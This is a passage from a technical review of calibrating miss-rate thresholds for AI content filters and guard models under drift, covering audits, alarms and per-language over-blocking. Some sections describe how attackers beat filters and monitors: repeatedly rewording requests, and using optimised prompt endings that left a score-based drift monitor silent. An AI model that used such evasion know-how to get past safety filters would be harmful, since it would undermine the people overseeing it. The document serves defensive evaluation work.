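$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\left(\frac{S_{\max}}{\eta_1} + \frac{4B\sqrt{\rho\kappa D}}{\eta_1\lambda} + 2B(2\kappa+1)\right) + \kappa B,$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the largest score, $D$ bounds the size of the inputs and $\rho$ measures how steeply the kernel falls away. Stronger or sharper localisation increases $\kappa$ or $\rho$ and therefore the error. The last term, $\kappa B$, doesn't shrink however long the filter runs.

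Zecchin and Simeone's experiments use $\kappa = 1$. For yes/no misses $B$ is also 1, so the bound allows a gap of more than 100 percentage points and is useless. Reducing $\kappa$ fixes the last term but not the term divided by $\lambda$, which they set to 0.0001. With $\kappa = 1$, $\eta_1 = 1$ and inputs of length 1, that term alone stays above 100 points until the filter has processed more than a billion harmful outputs, so the case for L-ARC rests on its experiments.

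### Tumours and radio beams

The main experiment uses the polyp-marking task again, with the same 10% limit on the average share of pixels missed. Zecchin and Simeone ran ARC and L-ARC on a stream of 2,098 images from five collections, then tested the resulting thresholds on 50 held-out images from each collection. L-ARC's inputs were five features from the polyp-marking model's last hidden layer and didn't include which collection an image came from.

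Both methods quickly reached a 10% miss rate over the stream. On the held-out images, ARC missed 8% in the easiest collection and 32% in the hardest. L-ARC made the rates more even, mainly by marking a larger area in the hardest collection, and marked about the same area as ARC in collections where the miss rate was already low. ARC's overall average on the held-out images was above 10%. The test design may partly explain this, since each collection supplied 50 test images regardless of its share of the stream.

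L-ARC has to store every past input, which for a filter would mean keeping data on every confirmed harmful output. A version that kept only the latest 1,500 inputs did nearly as well, while one that kept 500 performed close to ordinary ARC.

The beam experiment compared L-ARC with both ARC and Mondrian ARC. A simulated transmitter chose which of 11 radio beams to try for each receiver in a built-up area, and the loss was the share of the best available signal that the chosen beams did not deliver. Mondrian ARC used two groups, locations near the transmitter and locations far from it. After 25,000 steps, all three methods met the long-run target. L-ARC used fewer beams than the other two and gave a satisfactory signal across the whole area, while ARC and Mondrian ARC left coverage uneven.

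Buildings cast radio shadows that don't follow a near/far boundary, so the two-group split that L-ARC beat was a poor one. The result is still useful for an operator who doesn't know where the filter's weak spots are. The experiment doesn't show how L-ARC would compare with separate thresholds for groups that match those weak spots, such as well-chosen languages.

### Meeting the target proves little about localisation

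Opoku and Banahene's PromptShift-CRC combines localisation with online updates in a different way. It gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, falls back on the most recent prompts if few past prompts are similar, and sets its threshold from the weighted scores. It then updates the level by the usual rule.

The long-run theorem holds for any weights, even ones picked at random, because its proof uses only the updates and what happens at the extremes. If a localised method has a 5% miss rate over a long stream, the updates alone could explain it. To show that localisation helps, an experiment has to look at particular groups or periods and compare methods that are equally strict.

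Opoku and Banahene tested this on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings rated for toxicity. They had the language model GPT-2 continue 4,000 of them and scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier. Each method predicted a ceiling for the toxicity of the next continuation, with the aim that 10% would exceed it. This is an error rate over all outputs, so it isn't a filter's miss rate. To create sudden changes, they sorted the prompts into four bands by toxicity and ran the bands in all 24 orders. The main measure was the error rate in the 150 steps after each change:

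| Method | Error rate after a change (target 10%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 14.4% |
| Recent window, no updates | 11.4% |
| Short recent window with updates | 10.0% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.5% |
| Longest recent window with updates | 9.3% |

Most of PromptShift-CRC's improvement came from updating the threshold. Similarity weights did better than a short window, but a long window without weights did equally well. A repeat with another language model and classifier gave the same pattern. Over five sets of synthetic streams, the method's error after a change in the stream averaged 9.0% with the updates and 21.4% without them.

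The weights barely localised at their standard setting. For a prompt from the most toxic band, past prompts from the same band received only 1.03 times as much weight as others. Narrowing the kernel to a quarter of its width did localise the weights, but errors after a change still moved by no more than about half a point at equal strictness. The researchers say this is because the embeddings (the numbers that represent each prompt) group prompts by topic, which is a weak guide to risk. PromptShift-CRC's one practical advantage is that it avoids the worst window without anyone having to choose one. DtACI, which runs several step sizes at once and weights them by their results, matched or beat PromptShift-CRC in most settings.

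They also ran L-ARC with its default settings. On the synthetic streams, its error rate after a change was 1.8 to 3.6 points higher than with simple windows at equal strictness. With a step a tenth as large, it missed the long-run target, and the difference grew to 17 to 24 points. It tied with the windows on two question-answering benchmarks. On RealToxicityPrompts, it did 0.3 points better with one language model, which is within the noise, and 0.6 points worse with the other.

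These results don't contradict the tumour experiment. Zecchin and Simeone compared error rates between kinds of image after calibration, while Opoku and Banahene measured how quickly a method recovers from a change. The tumour features also came from the model that made the mistakes, whereas the prompt features came from a general-purpose text encoder. An operator who wants to try L-ARC on a filter should probably take features from the guard model itself and judge the result by miss rates within each language.

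Lai and Raskutti point out that a narrow kernel adapts to local differences but is noisy, while a wide one hides those differences. They run several widths side by side and shift weight among them as feedback arrives.

### The misses nobody sees

All of these methods rely on detecting the filter's misses. Staff are more likely to review blocked outputs than passed ones, because users appeal against blocks. If they review only blocked outputs, every harmful output they confirm is a catch, so the threshold only rises. Starting from 0.4, it would reach 1 after 1,200 confirmed catches if harmful outputs kept scoring above it, and the operator would record a miss rate of zero throughout.

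User reports reveal only some of the harmful content that the filter misses. People may report insults they receive, but someone who asked for bomb-making instructions won't report getting them.

*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) demonstrates the problem in simulated streams of 20,000 steps, in which a changing policy determines which outcomes are recorded. Ordinary updating kept the error rate on recorded cases almost exactly at its 10% target, but the true error rate, which includes unrecorded cases, moved further from the target as the simulated shift grew stronger.

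If reviewers never see passed outputs, no updating rule can solve this, because a stream with no missed harm looks the same to them as one in which many harmful outputs score just below the threshold. Kotte proves a related result for systems that learn outcomes only for the outputs they release. If the data can shift arbitrarily, such a system can guarantee a limit on its released errors at all times only by releasing nothing. Fixed thresholds and ordinary updating exceeded their limits in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets. A monitor that also received labels for withheld outputs never exceeded its limit, and it released 65% to 97% of outputs where the target was feasible.

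Ge and colleagues study a milder case, called semi-bandit feedback. For a filter, this means the operator sees the scores of caught outputs and learns that a miss has occurred, but doesn't see the missed output's score. If the operator ignores misses, harmful outputs look easier to catch than they are. The threshold then rises, the filter misses more, and the data become more misleading.

The algorithm starts at the strictest threshold and only loosens it from there. At each step, it computes an upper confidence bound on the miss rate at every threshold and moves to the most lenient one whose bound is within the allowed miss rate. It records each missed item as if the item's score equaled the current threshold. With probability at least $1-2/T$, the threshold is never too lenient at any of the $T$ steps.

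This would be slow for a filter. With a 5% limit and a planned run of 10,000 harmful outputs, the filter would have to block everything until it had seen almost 3,700 of them. The method also needs independent examples from one unchanging source. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) removes that assumption by treating each possible threshold as an option whose reward the algorithm learns by trying it. But both methods still need someone to report every miss, and a content filter's operator doesn't have that information.

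### Random audits of passed outputs

The operator can get unbiased information by having staff review a random sample of passed outputs. If each output has a 1% chance of review, each miss staff find represents 100 misses on average, so the update should count it 100 times. This is inverse-probability weighting, which *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) traces to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator for missing data.

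Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, built it into the updating rule for robots that only sometimes receive a human correction. In a filter's terms, the rule becomes

$$t_{i+1} = t_i + \frac{\eta}{p_i}\,(\alpha - m_i)\,o_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that staff review harmful output $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. If staff review everything that the filter blocks, $p_i$ is 1 for catches. Averaged over the random choice of reviews, the threshold moves as it would with full information. The average gap from the limit is then at most $(1/\eta + 1/p)/T$, where $p$ is the lowest review probability.

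With a 1% audit and a step of 0.01, the bound is $200/T$, or 2 percentage points after 10,000 harmful outputs. The threshold can still swing widely while the average miss rate stays within this bound. Each miss the audit finds lowers the threshold by 0.95. If the threshold was 0.5, it falls to −0.45, and the filter then blocks everything until it has caught another 900 harmful outputs. With a step of 0.0001, each miss found lowers the threshold by 0.0095, but the bound grows to $10{,}100/T$, which is still over 100 percentage points after 10,000 harmful outputs.

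Zhao, Simmons and colleagues found the same trade-off when they predicted Amazon's share price and saw the true price only 10% of the time. With small steps, the prediction intervals were narrow and contained the true price about as often as intended. With a large step, dividing by the review probability made the intervals much wider. In *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) developed a version that can also use prior knowledge about where the threshold should be. This could help a new language group, whose threshold would otherwise start from a guess.

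The noise is easiest to see in a single group. Suppose a language has 20,000 outputs a month, of which 200 are harmful. The filter blocks 1,000 outputs, including 190 of the harmful ones, and passes 19,000, including the other 10. Its true miss rate is 5%. The operator estimates the number of misses by counting those found in the audit and dividing by the share reviewed:

| Share of passed outputs reviewed | Reviews per month | Chance of finding no misses | Misses each find stands for | Standard deviation of the estimate (true value 10) |
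|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 190 | 90% | 100 | 31 |
| 10% | 1,900 | 35% | 10 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 9,500 | 0.1% | 2 | 3.2 |

With a 1% audit, the operator would find no misses in nine months out of ten. In the tenth, it would usually find one and estimate that there had been 100. Even with a 10% audit, the estimate has a standard deviation nearly as large as the actual number of misses, and auditing 20 languages of this size at that rate would take 38,000 reviews a month.

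Varying the review probability with the harm score can give a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews. Suppose eight of the ten misses are among the 1,000 passed outputs that score just below the threshold. If staff review half of those and 1,400 of the other 18,000, they still do 1,900 reviews, but the standard deviation falls from 9.5 to about 5.6. They should still review some low-scoring outputs, because a new attack may well produce harmful outputs that receive very low scores.

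The weights are correct only if the operator knows the real review probabilities. If reviewers skip long or upsetting conversations, or swap in ones that look more interesting, the recorded probabilities are wrong and the bias returns. Software should therefore draw the sample, and somebody should follow up on cases that reviewers leave unfinished.

### A safety monitor that learns only from queries

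In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) tested random label queries on AI safety data. At each step, their algorithm either makes a prediction and gets no feedback, or requests the true label and makes no prediction. It uses each label to calculate how every candidate threshold would have performed, and inverse-probability weighting to estimate performance over the whole stream. It favours thresholds whose predictions usually include the right answer without listing too many labels.

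The data came from WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary prompts and adversarial rewrites. The monitor, trained only on ordinary prompts, sorted prompts into one safe class and 13 risk classes. Its accuracy fell from 78.5% on ordinary prompts to 59.1% on the rewrites. The algorithm requested labels for about 5% of prompts. A standard updating method that received every label gave slightly more precise answers at similar coverage.

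The performance was much better than the guarantee. With 6,404 adversarial prompts and 32 candidate thresholds, the theorem allows coverage to fall 25 points below the chosen level. Reducing that to one point would take about 100 million prompts. Coverage here also counts safe prompts and the type of risk, so it could be high even if the monitor missed many harmful prompts. The theorem assumes the stream of prompts is fixed in advance, but real attackers change their prompts after seeing what gets through.

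### Late verdicts and busy reviewers

Reviews also take time. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, show that delay alone has a limited effect on the guarantee. If the operator applies each correction when the verdict arrives, a maximum delay of $d$ steps adds $d/T$ to the long-run bound. With a step size of 0.01, scores from 0 to 1 and verdicts up to 200 harmful outputs late, the bound after 10,000 harmful outputs rises from about one percentage point to three.

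A more serious problem arises when the review team can keep only $K$ cases open at a time and loses the rest. Wang and Simeone's method randomly chooses which cases to follow and for how long, then weights the verdicts to make up for those it never receives. Averaged over these choices, the gap shrinks in proportion to $(d/T)^{K/(K+1)}$. The gap counts every case, including those without a verdict. Reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many cases if the team can follow one at a time, about 18 times as many if it can follow four, and ten times as many if there is no limit. A team that can follow only a few cases at a time can therefore come close to the unlimited rate, but a small language group still has to wait for enough harmful outputs.

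## Finding and answering drift

Updating the threshold after each verdict counteracts drift but doesn't identify it. An operator who has promised speakers of each language a miss rate of at most 5% also needs to know whether that promise still holds, which depends on what has changed.

### Which promises survive which changes

As with HaloGuard's English and Hindi, a change in the mix of languages can break a marginal guarantee but not per-language ones. Suppose a filter misses 2% of harmful outputs in Spanish and 15% in Tamil. If 90% of harmful outputs are in Spanish and 10% in Tamil, the overall miss rate is 3.3%. If the mix shifts to 60% Spanish and 40% Tamil, the overall rate rises to 7.2%, above a marginal limit of 5%.

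A change within a language can break both kinds of guarantee. Suppose the operator has recalibrated the Tamil threshold to a 5% miss rate, and then a new kind of harm that always gets through grows to 10% of harmful Tamil outputs. The miss rate in Tamil becomes

$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 14.5\%.$$

Whether a change is a new mix of groups or a change within a group depends on how finely the operator has divided the outputs. If the miss rates of 2% and 15% belonged to two dialects of one language that shared a threshold, the same shift from 90/10 to 60/40 would break the language's guarantee. Separate thresholds for the dialects would prevent this, so finer groups protect against more kinds of drift.

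An average can also hide a new kind of harm. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a classifier can reach 90% coverage by covering every familiar example and failing on all the unfamiliar ones. Likewise, a filter that misses 2% of familiar harm can miss all of a new kind and stay within a 5% limit, as long as the new kind makes up no more than 3% of harmful outputs.

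| What changes | Marginal guarantee | Per-group guarantee | What the operator can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common harm is, equally in every group | Holds | Holds | Everything |
| The mix of groups | Can fail | Holds | Everything, with new weights for the overall figure |
| The kinds of harm within a group | Can fail | Can fail | Old examples, for the old kinds only |
| The model that writes the outputs | Can fail | Can fail | Little, until people label new outputs |
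| The guard model or its instructions | Can fail | Can fail | Labelled outputs, after rescoring |
| The content policy | Can fail | Can fail | Outputs, after relabelling |

### Model updates and new topics

A new guard model gives different scores to the same outputs. The operator can run it on the existing calibration set and recompute every threshold without new labels, provided that nobody used those outputs to train the new model.

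A new generating model is harder to handle because its outputs differ. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-Guard's calibration error was nearly five times as large on Solar's responses as on Llama 2's. An operator who replaces the generating model therefore needs labelled harmful outputs from the new one, in every group.

New topics and attacks arrive without notice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on published prompts and on 145 newly written ones, nearly all of them harmful. Every model did worse on the new prompts. The best model overall judged about nine in ten published prompts correctly but only about a third of the new ones. The most stable model's accuracy fell by only a few percentage points. Young suspects some guards had seen the published prompts in training. The new prompts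 may also have been harder, since many were disguised as research or business requests.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It removed four risk topics from the guard's training data, which is one way to simulate new harms. On three of them, the guard did about as well as it had with the full training data. On copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%, so it missed over a third of those prompts. Some new topics are similar enough to familiar harms for a filter to catch them, but an operator can't assume that the next one will be.

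### Old per-group thresholds may not transfer

Per-group thresholds still hold when the mix of groups changes, but a change of style can affect every group at once. Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested this with three image classifiers in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* They calibrated each classifier on photographs to return a set of labels that includes the correct one 90% of the time, then tested it on sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object.

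Overall coverage on sketches was still about 86%. But 10% to 12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, which almost never happens by chance when true coverage is 90%, and the worst class had 0% coverage. Setting a separate threshold for each class on photographs left the share of failing classes essentially unchanged. Those thresholds correlated only weakly with the ones sketches required (rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.20).

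Nothing Sharma and Dutta measured on photographs predicted which classes would fail. Raising the coverage target to 99.9% didn't solve the problem either. One classifier then returned 453 of the 1,000 labels on average, and its worst class still had only 31% coverage. A method that used unlabelled sketches restored average coverage to about 90% but left the worst class at zero coverage. Using labelled sketches of every class raised the worst class's coverage to 75%.

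Language groups may do better, because a filter can usually recognise a language, whereas these classes were the answers the model had to predict. Still, after a broad change, a good overall miss rate is weak evidence about any one language, so the operator needs newly labelled examples from each language.

### People who search for misses

A miss-rate guarantee covers an average over harmful outputs like those in the calibration set, but someone trying to beat the filter doesn't choose at random from such outputs. If the filter misses 5% of them, a person who keeps rewording a request will get a harmful output through after 20 attempts on average, assuming that the model complies each time and the misses are independent. Lowering the miss rate to 0.1% raises this to 1,000 attempts, which a script can make. Attackers can also do better than random guessing, because they learn from each block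 which wording to avoid.

Once a wording reliably evades the filter, its miss rate is close to 100% for everyone who copies it. The guarantee limits how common such gaps were in past behaviour, but not how quickly people can find one or how heavily they then use it. Recalibrating on the new attack closes that gap, but attackers then search for another, so the calibration set always reflects earlier attacks.

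Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to cover attacks that the operator can list in advance. The operator applies every listed change to each calibration example and counts a miss if any version gets through. If a filter's list contained 30 disguises, such as misspelling, translation and role play, the operator would calibrate on the lowest score among each harmful output and its 30 disguised versions.

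The resulting guarantee holds even if someone hides a new harmful output with the most effective disguise on the list. It requires a stricter threshold and doesn't cover disguises missing from the list. For images, the list can include every small change to the pixels, but nobody can list every way to reword a text.

### Reweighting old examples

When future outputs resemble some calibration examples more than others, the operator can give those examples more weight. The correct weight for an example with features $x$ is the likelihood ratio $w(x)$, which is how common such outputs are now divided by how common they were in the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend conformal risk control to this case. For a filter, the threshold for a new output $x$ is the highest $t$ for which

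$$\frac{\sum_i w(X_i)\,m_i(t) + w(x)}{\sum_i w(X_i) + w(x)} \le \alpha,$$

where $m_i(t)$ is 1 if the filter would miss calibration example $i$ at threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise.

An operator has 900 harmful examples in Spanish and 100 in Tamil, and a shared threshold misses 18 and 15 of them. When the Spanish-Tamil mix shifts from 90/10 to 60/40, each Spanish example gets a weight of 60/90, or 0.67, and each Tamil example gets 40/10, or 4. The weighted miss rate is 7.2%, so the operator has to lower the threshold to get back to 5%. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. Here it falls from 1,000 to 500.

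The guarantee holds only if the weights are correct and the relationship between an output's features and its loss hasn't changed. If the weights depend only on language, the operator has to compute them from the language mix of harmful outputs rather than of all traffic, because attackers may switch languages while other users don't.

Weighting also can't make up for harms missing from the calibration set. An output unlike anything in that set has a very large $w(x)$, so no threshold passes the test and the filter blocks the output. This is safe, but it can block a lot of harmless new material, and it depends on the operator recognising that the output is unusual.

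In practice, operators have to estimate the weights, and the estimate can fail without warning. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish 300 calibration prompts from new ones, using the guard models' internal representations (768 to 4,096 numbers per prompt), and turned its odds into weights. For three of the four guards, the classifier separated old from new prompts perfectly, so every calibration prompt received the same minimum weight and the weighting had almost no effect.

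Compressing the representations to 32 numbers raised coverage on a collection of jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a 90% target. But Llama Guard's 300 calibration prompts then had an effective sample size of only about 20, so its new threshold was based on little data. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both guards.

These gains may not carry over to a filter calibrated on harmful outputs. Leong calibrated only on harmless prompts and tested on harmful ones, so the labels changed along with the wording. Leong also fixed the new prompt's weight at 1, which removes the protection against unfamiliar outputs.

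### How far off a threshold could be

Some bounds account for differences between the calibration data and future outputs. They use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For ordinary unweighted calibration, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average miss rate is at most $\alpha$ plus the sum of the distances between each calibration example's distribution and the new example's distribution. With 200 calibration examples at a distance of only 0.01 each, the sum adds 200 percentage points, which makes the bound useless.

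Opoku and Banahene give a bound for weighted calibration that uses a weighted average instead. If past example $s$ has weight $p_s$ and the weights add up to 1, the chance of an error at step $t$ is at most

$$\alpha + 2\sum_s p_s\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(L_s, L_t),$$

where $L_s$ is the distribution of risk scores for prompts like $s$. If 80% of the weight is on examples that match the new prompt and 20% is on examples at a distance of 0.3, a 5% limit becomes 17%.

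The operator doesn't know these distances. Opoku and Banahene replace them with a prompt drift $D_t$, the weighted average distance between the features of past prompts and those of the current one. The extra term is then at most $2\Lambda D_t$, where $\Lambda$ is the fastest rate at which the risk distribution can change as the features change. The operator can compute $D_t$ but not $\Lambda$, so they call the bound "not a computable certificate". For a drift of 0.1, the extra error is at most 2 percentage points if $\Lambda$ is 0.1, but at most 40 points if $\Lambda$ is 2. The bound also assumes that the same features always lead to the same distribution of risk, and a model update can break that assumption.

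### When the new mix is unknown

Sometimes the operator knows the groups but not how common each one has become. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, handle this with a second model that estimates the probability $\hat\lambda_k$ that a new input belongs to group $k$. Translated to a filter, their rule picks the highest threshold $t$ for which

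$$\sum_k \hat\lambda_k\,\frac{M_k(t)+1}{n_k+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $M_k(t)$ is the number of misses among group $k$'s $n_k$ harmful examples. If the model is certain of the group, this is the group's own threshold. If it is unsure, the groups share the threshold in proportion to their probabilities.

The paper has three versions of the method:

1. The operator calculates a threshold for each input from that input's own probabilities. The proof requires these to be correct on average among inputs with the same estimate, in every possible mix.
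2. The operator averages the probabilities over a batch of new inputs and uses one threshold. Only the average has to be right in each mix.
3. The operator has no group labels, so the method keeps the calibration examples most similar to the new input and weights them by similarity. Wang and colleagues tested this version but did not prove a guarantee for it.

In image tests with 26 groups and 100 random mixes, the versions with group labels reached their 95% coverage target in every mix, while standard calibration fell short in some. The version without group labels reached the target in most.

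Wang and colleagues also tested the version without group labels on detecting hallucinations (false answers) from the language model Llama 3 8B. They calibrated only on hallucinated answers, much as a miss-rate guarantee uses only harmful outputs. They mixed questions from a trivia collection and a set of mathematics problems in 100 different ways. With standard calibration, the detector caught about the intended share of hallucinations on average, but the share varied widely between mixes. Similarity weighting reduced that variation.

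The test used trivia and arithmetic, which are easy to tell apart, so its results are more encouraging for languages than for closely related dialects. All three versions also assume that new inputs come from a mixture of known groups, but a new jailbreak may not belong to any of them.

### Watching the scores

Harm scores are available immediately, unlike reviewers' verdicts, so an operator can check for drift by comparing recent scores with older ones. Leong tested a monitor that raises an alarm when the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores differs too much from a reference. In 86.8% of 800 runs, which covered four guards and five kinds of change, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and no false alarm on a matching unchanged stream. With the 100-score window, it took about 40 prompts on average to raise the alarm.

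In these runs, the stream switched from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the alarm showed that the traffic had changed, not that the guard had become less accurate. Smaller changes were much harder to detect. In a simulation, the monitor reached an 80% detection rate only when the new prompts made up 20% of the traffic. A method that accumulates small differences (CUSUM) reached the same rate at 4%, but took about 930 prompts.

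Ordinary variety in prompts can also set off the monitor. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, the false alarm rate for one guard rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. A successful attack may not set it off. One test used 22 prompts whose endings an algorithm had optimised to fool the same guard. Most of the scores looked like those of harmless text, so the monitor raised no valid alarm in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard gave most of these prompts high scores, so comparing two guards can reveal some attacks that one guard alone would miss.

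A large change in scores may be harmless if it happens far from the threshold. In a question-answering test by Opoku and Banahene, the median risk score ranged from 0.10 to 0.55 across subject areas, but the 90th percentile, which determined the threshold, stayed between 0.955 and 0.980. When the subject changed, a fixed threshold still had an error rate of 9.7%, just under the 10% target. For a content filter, the scores to watch are those of the lowest-scoring harmful outputs, and identifying those outputs requires labels.

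### Alarms based on misses

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a method that raises an alarm only when a change makes errors meaningfully more common. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the model's original error rate and a lower bound on its current one, and raises the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. An operator can also compare the lower bound with a fixed limit, such as a 5% miss rate. The method needs true labels for at least some outputs, though they can arrive late.

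In one test, shifting handwritten digits sideways hurt a classifier more than other distortions did, although people would hardly notice the shift. In another, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently did significant harm. An alarm that responded to every visible change would also have gone off for the harmless ones.

An operator who checks for drift every week needs a test designed for repeated use, because an ordinary test with a 10% false alarm rate adds another chance of a false alarm each time it is run. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a standard confidence bound, and its cumulative false alarm rate soon exceeded 10%. They instead use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm within the limit.

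Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a betting game. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the miss rate is above $\alpha$. After $T$ harmful outputs, the gambler's wealth is

$$W_T = \prod_{i=1}^{T}\big(1+\lambda_i(m_i-\alpha)\big),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the verdict. The alarm sounds when wealth reaches $1/\delta$.

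With a 5% limit and a bet of 2, each miss multiplies the wealth by 2.9 and each catch multiplies it by 0.9. At a true miss rate of 5%, the average multiplier is 1, so the chance that wealth ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. If the miss rate jumps to 14.5%, wealth tends to grow, and the alarm sounds after roughly 40 harmful outputs on average.

A long period with a low miss rate can delay the alarm. With the same fixed bet, 200 harmful outputs at a 5% miss rate would reduce the gambler's wealth so much that the alarm would need nearly 150 more harmful outputs after the jump. Timans and colleagues shorten such delays by adjusting the bets and using only recent data, though a short window can cause more false alarms.

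Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another remedy: start a new test at every step and respond to the first alarm from any of them. The guarantee then becomes an average wait of at least $1/\delta$ steps before a false alarm. With $\delta$ at 10%, that could be as few as ten harmful outputs. For an average wait of at least 1,000, the alarm has to sound at a wealth of 1,000, and detecting the jump to 14.5% takes about 115 harmful outputs.

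### Why small groups get late alarms

The betting test counts harmful outputs, so a group that produces few of them has to wait longer. Suppose the test starts when the miss rate changes and uses the best bet for the new rate. With a 5% limit and $\delta$ at 10%, the average wait is approximately:

| Harmful outputs per month | Miss rate rises to 14.5%, reviewers find every miss | Rises to 14.5%, reviewers audit 10% of passed outputs | Rises to 7%, reviewers find every miss |
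|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Under a day | 6 days | 10 days |
| 200 | 6 days | 2 months | 3 months |
| 15 | 3 months | 27 months | 43 months |

Real tests take longer because the operator doesn't know the new miss rate and so can't choose the best bet. The audit column assumes that reviewers see everything the filter blocks and a random sample of what it passes, and that each miss they find counts ten times.

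The detection delay grows quickly as the excess risk gets smaller. Timans and colleagues show that the delay depends inversely on the product of the excess risk and the size of the bet, and a small excess justifies only a small bet. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that less harmful changes take longer to detect.

Monitoring many groups delays detection further. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 20 groups at 10%, the operator can allow each group a 0.5% chance, which raises the alarm level from 10 to 200. Detecting the jump to 14.5% then takes about 90 harmful outputs per group instead of about 40. Finer groups can reveal a failure that an average would hide, but only after enough harmful outputs have arrived in the affected group.

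Machine labels might shorten the wait. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to detect shifts faster while limiting false alarms. When harm is rare, however, a judge model's mistakes can outnumber the misses the operator is trying to count.

A second model can also help staff choose what to review. In the *CorrectGuard* tests, models that learned from examples in their prompt judged whether a guardrail's decisions on unfamiliar datasets were correct. Their accuracy was 10 to 26 percentage points higher than it would have been if they had assumed the guardrail was always right. Staff could review the most doubtful decisions first, as long as they also audit a random sample of the others.

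### When to recalibrate, tighten or withdraw a claim

The operator should recalibrate before any planned change to the guard model, its instructions, the generating model or the content policy. If a new generating model has to launch before people have labelled enough of its outputs, the operator can use stricter thresholds in the meantime but should not publish a miss-rate limit for that model.

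If only the mix of groups has changed, the operator can keep the per-group thresholds and claims but should recompute any overall miss rate or stop publishing it. If an alarm is based on scores alone, the operator should run a larger random audit, because the alarm gives no direct evidence about misses.

When an alarm is based on misses, the operator should immediately lower the affected group's threshold. The operator should also withdraw the claim of a guarantee for that group, because lowering the threshold doesn't restore it. That requires harmful examples from after the drift began, at least 19 to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% on average, or 59 to guarantee it with 95% confidence. These examples should not include the outputs that set off the alarm, which are likely to contain an unusual number of misses.

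Timans and colleagues run their test on many thresholds at once, and if none remains valid, they take that as a sign that the model needs an update. A content filter always has at least one valid threshold, because blocking everything misses nothing. Its operator should therefore retrain when all the remaining valid thresholds block too much harmless content.

When someone finds a working jailbreak, the operator should block it and add it to future tests without waiting for a statistical alarm. The operator should also state that its published limits cover ordinary use and not deliberate searches for misses.

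Miss-rate claims for small groups also need an expiry date. For a group with 15 harmful outputs a month and a 10% audit, a near-tripling of the miss rate would take over two years to detect on average. Four months of outputs would include 60 harmful ones, just enough to recalibrate with 95% confidence, but only if reviewers found them all.

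## Weighing missed harm against over-blocking in each group

When a group's miss rate rises above its limit, the operator lowers that group's threshold, and the filter then blocks more harmless outputs. The size of the increase depends on how well the scores separate harmful from harmless outputs in that group. Two languages can therefore have the same miss rate even though the filter blocks far more harmless outputs in one than in the other.

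### Equal misses, unequal blocking

Suppose harm scores in each language follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless outputs average 0 and harmful ones average $d$. For a miss rate of $\alpha$, the operator sets the threshold at $d - z_\alpha$, where $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$ (1.645 for 5%). The filter then blocks harmless outputs at the rate

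$$\Phi(z_\alpha - d),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For a language with a gap of 3 and another with a gap of 1.5, this gives:

| Gap between harmful and harmless scores | Harmless outputs blocked at 5% misses | Harmless outputs blocked at 1% misses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 55.8% | 80% |

If each language has 100,000 outputs and 1% of them are harmful, the filter misses 50 harmful outputs in each language at the 5% miss-rate limit. It blocks about 8,700 harmless outputs in the stronger language and 55,200 in the weaker one.

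A shared threshold doesn't remove the difference. If the operator uses the stronger language's threshold for both languages, the filter blocks 8.8% of harmless outputs in each but misses 44% of harmful outputs in the weaker one.

### Only a better score lowers both errors

Conformal calibration can't remove this difference between languages because it only moves the threshold. Bista and colleagues write that "calibration is not discrimination", since someone who already knew the test labels could pick the same threshold by hand.

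To lower both errors, the operator has to widen the gap. In the weaker language, widening it from 1.5 to 2 would cut over-blocking at a 5% miss rate from 55.8% to 36%, and widening it to 2.5 would cut over-blocking to 20%. This mostly requires better training data for the weaker language, including harmless texts that look harmful.

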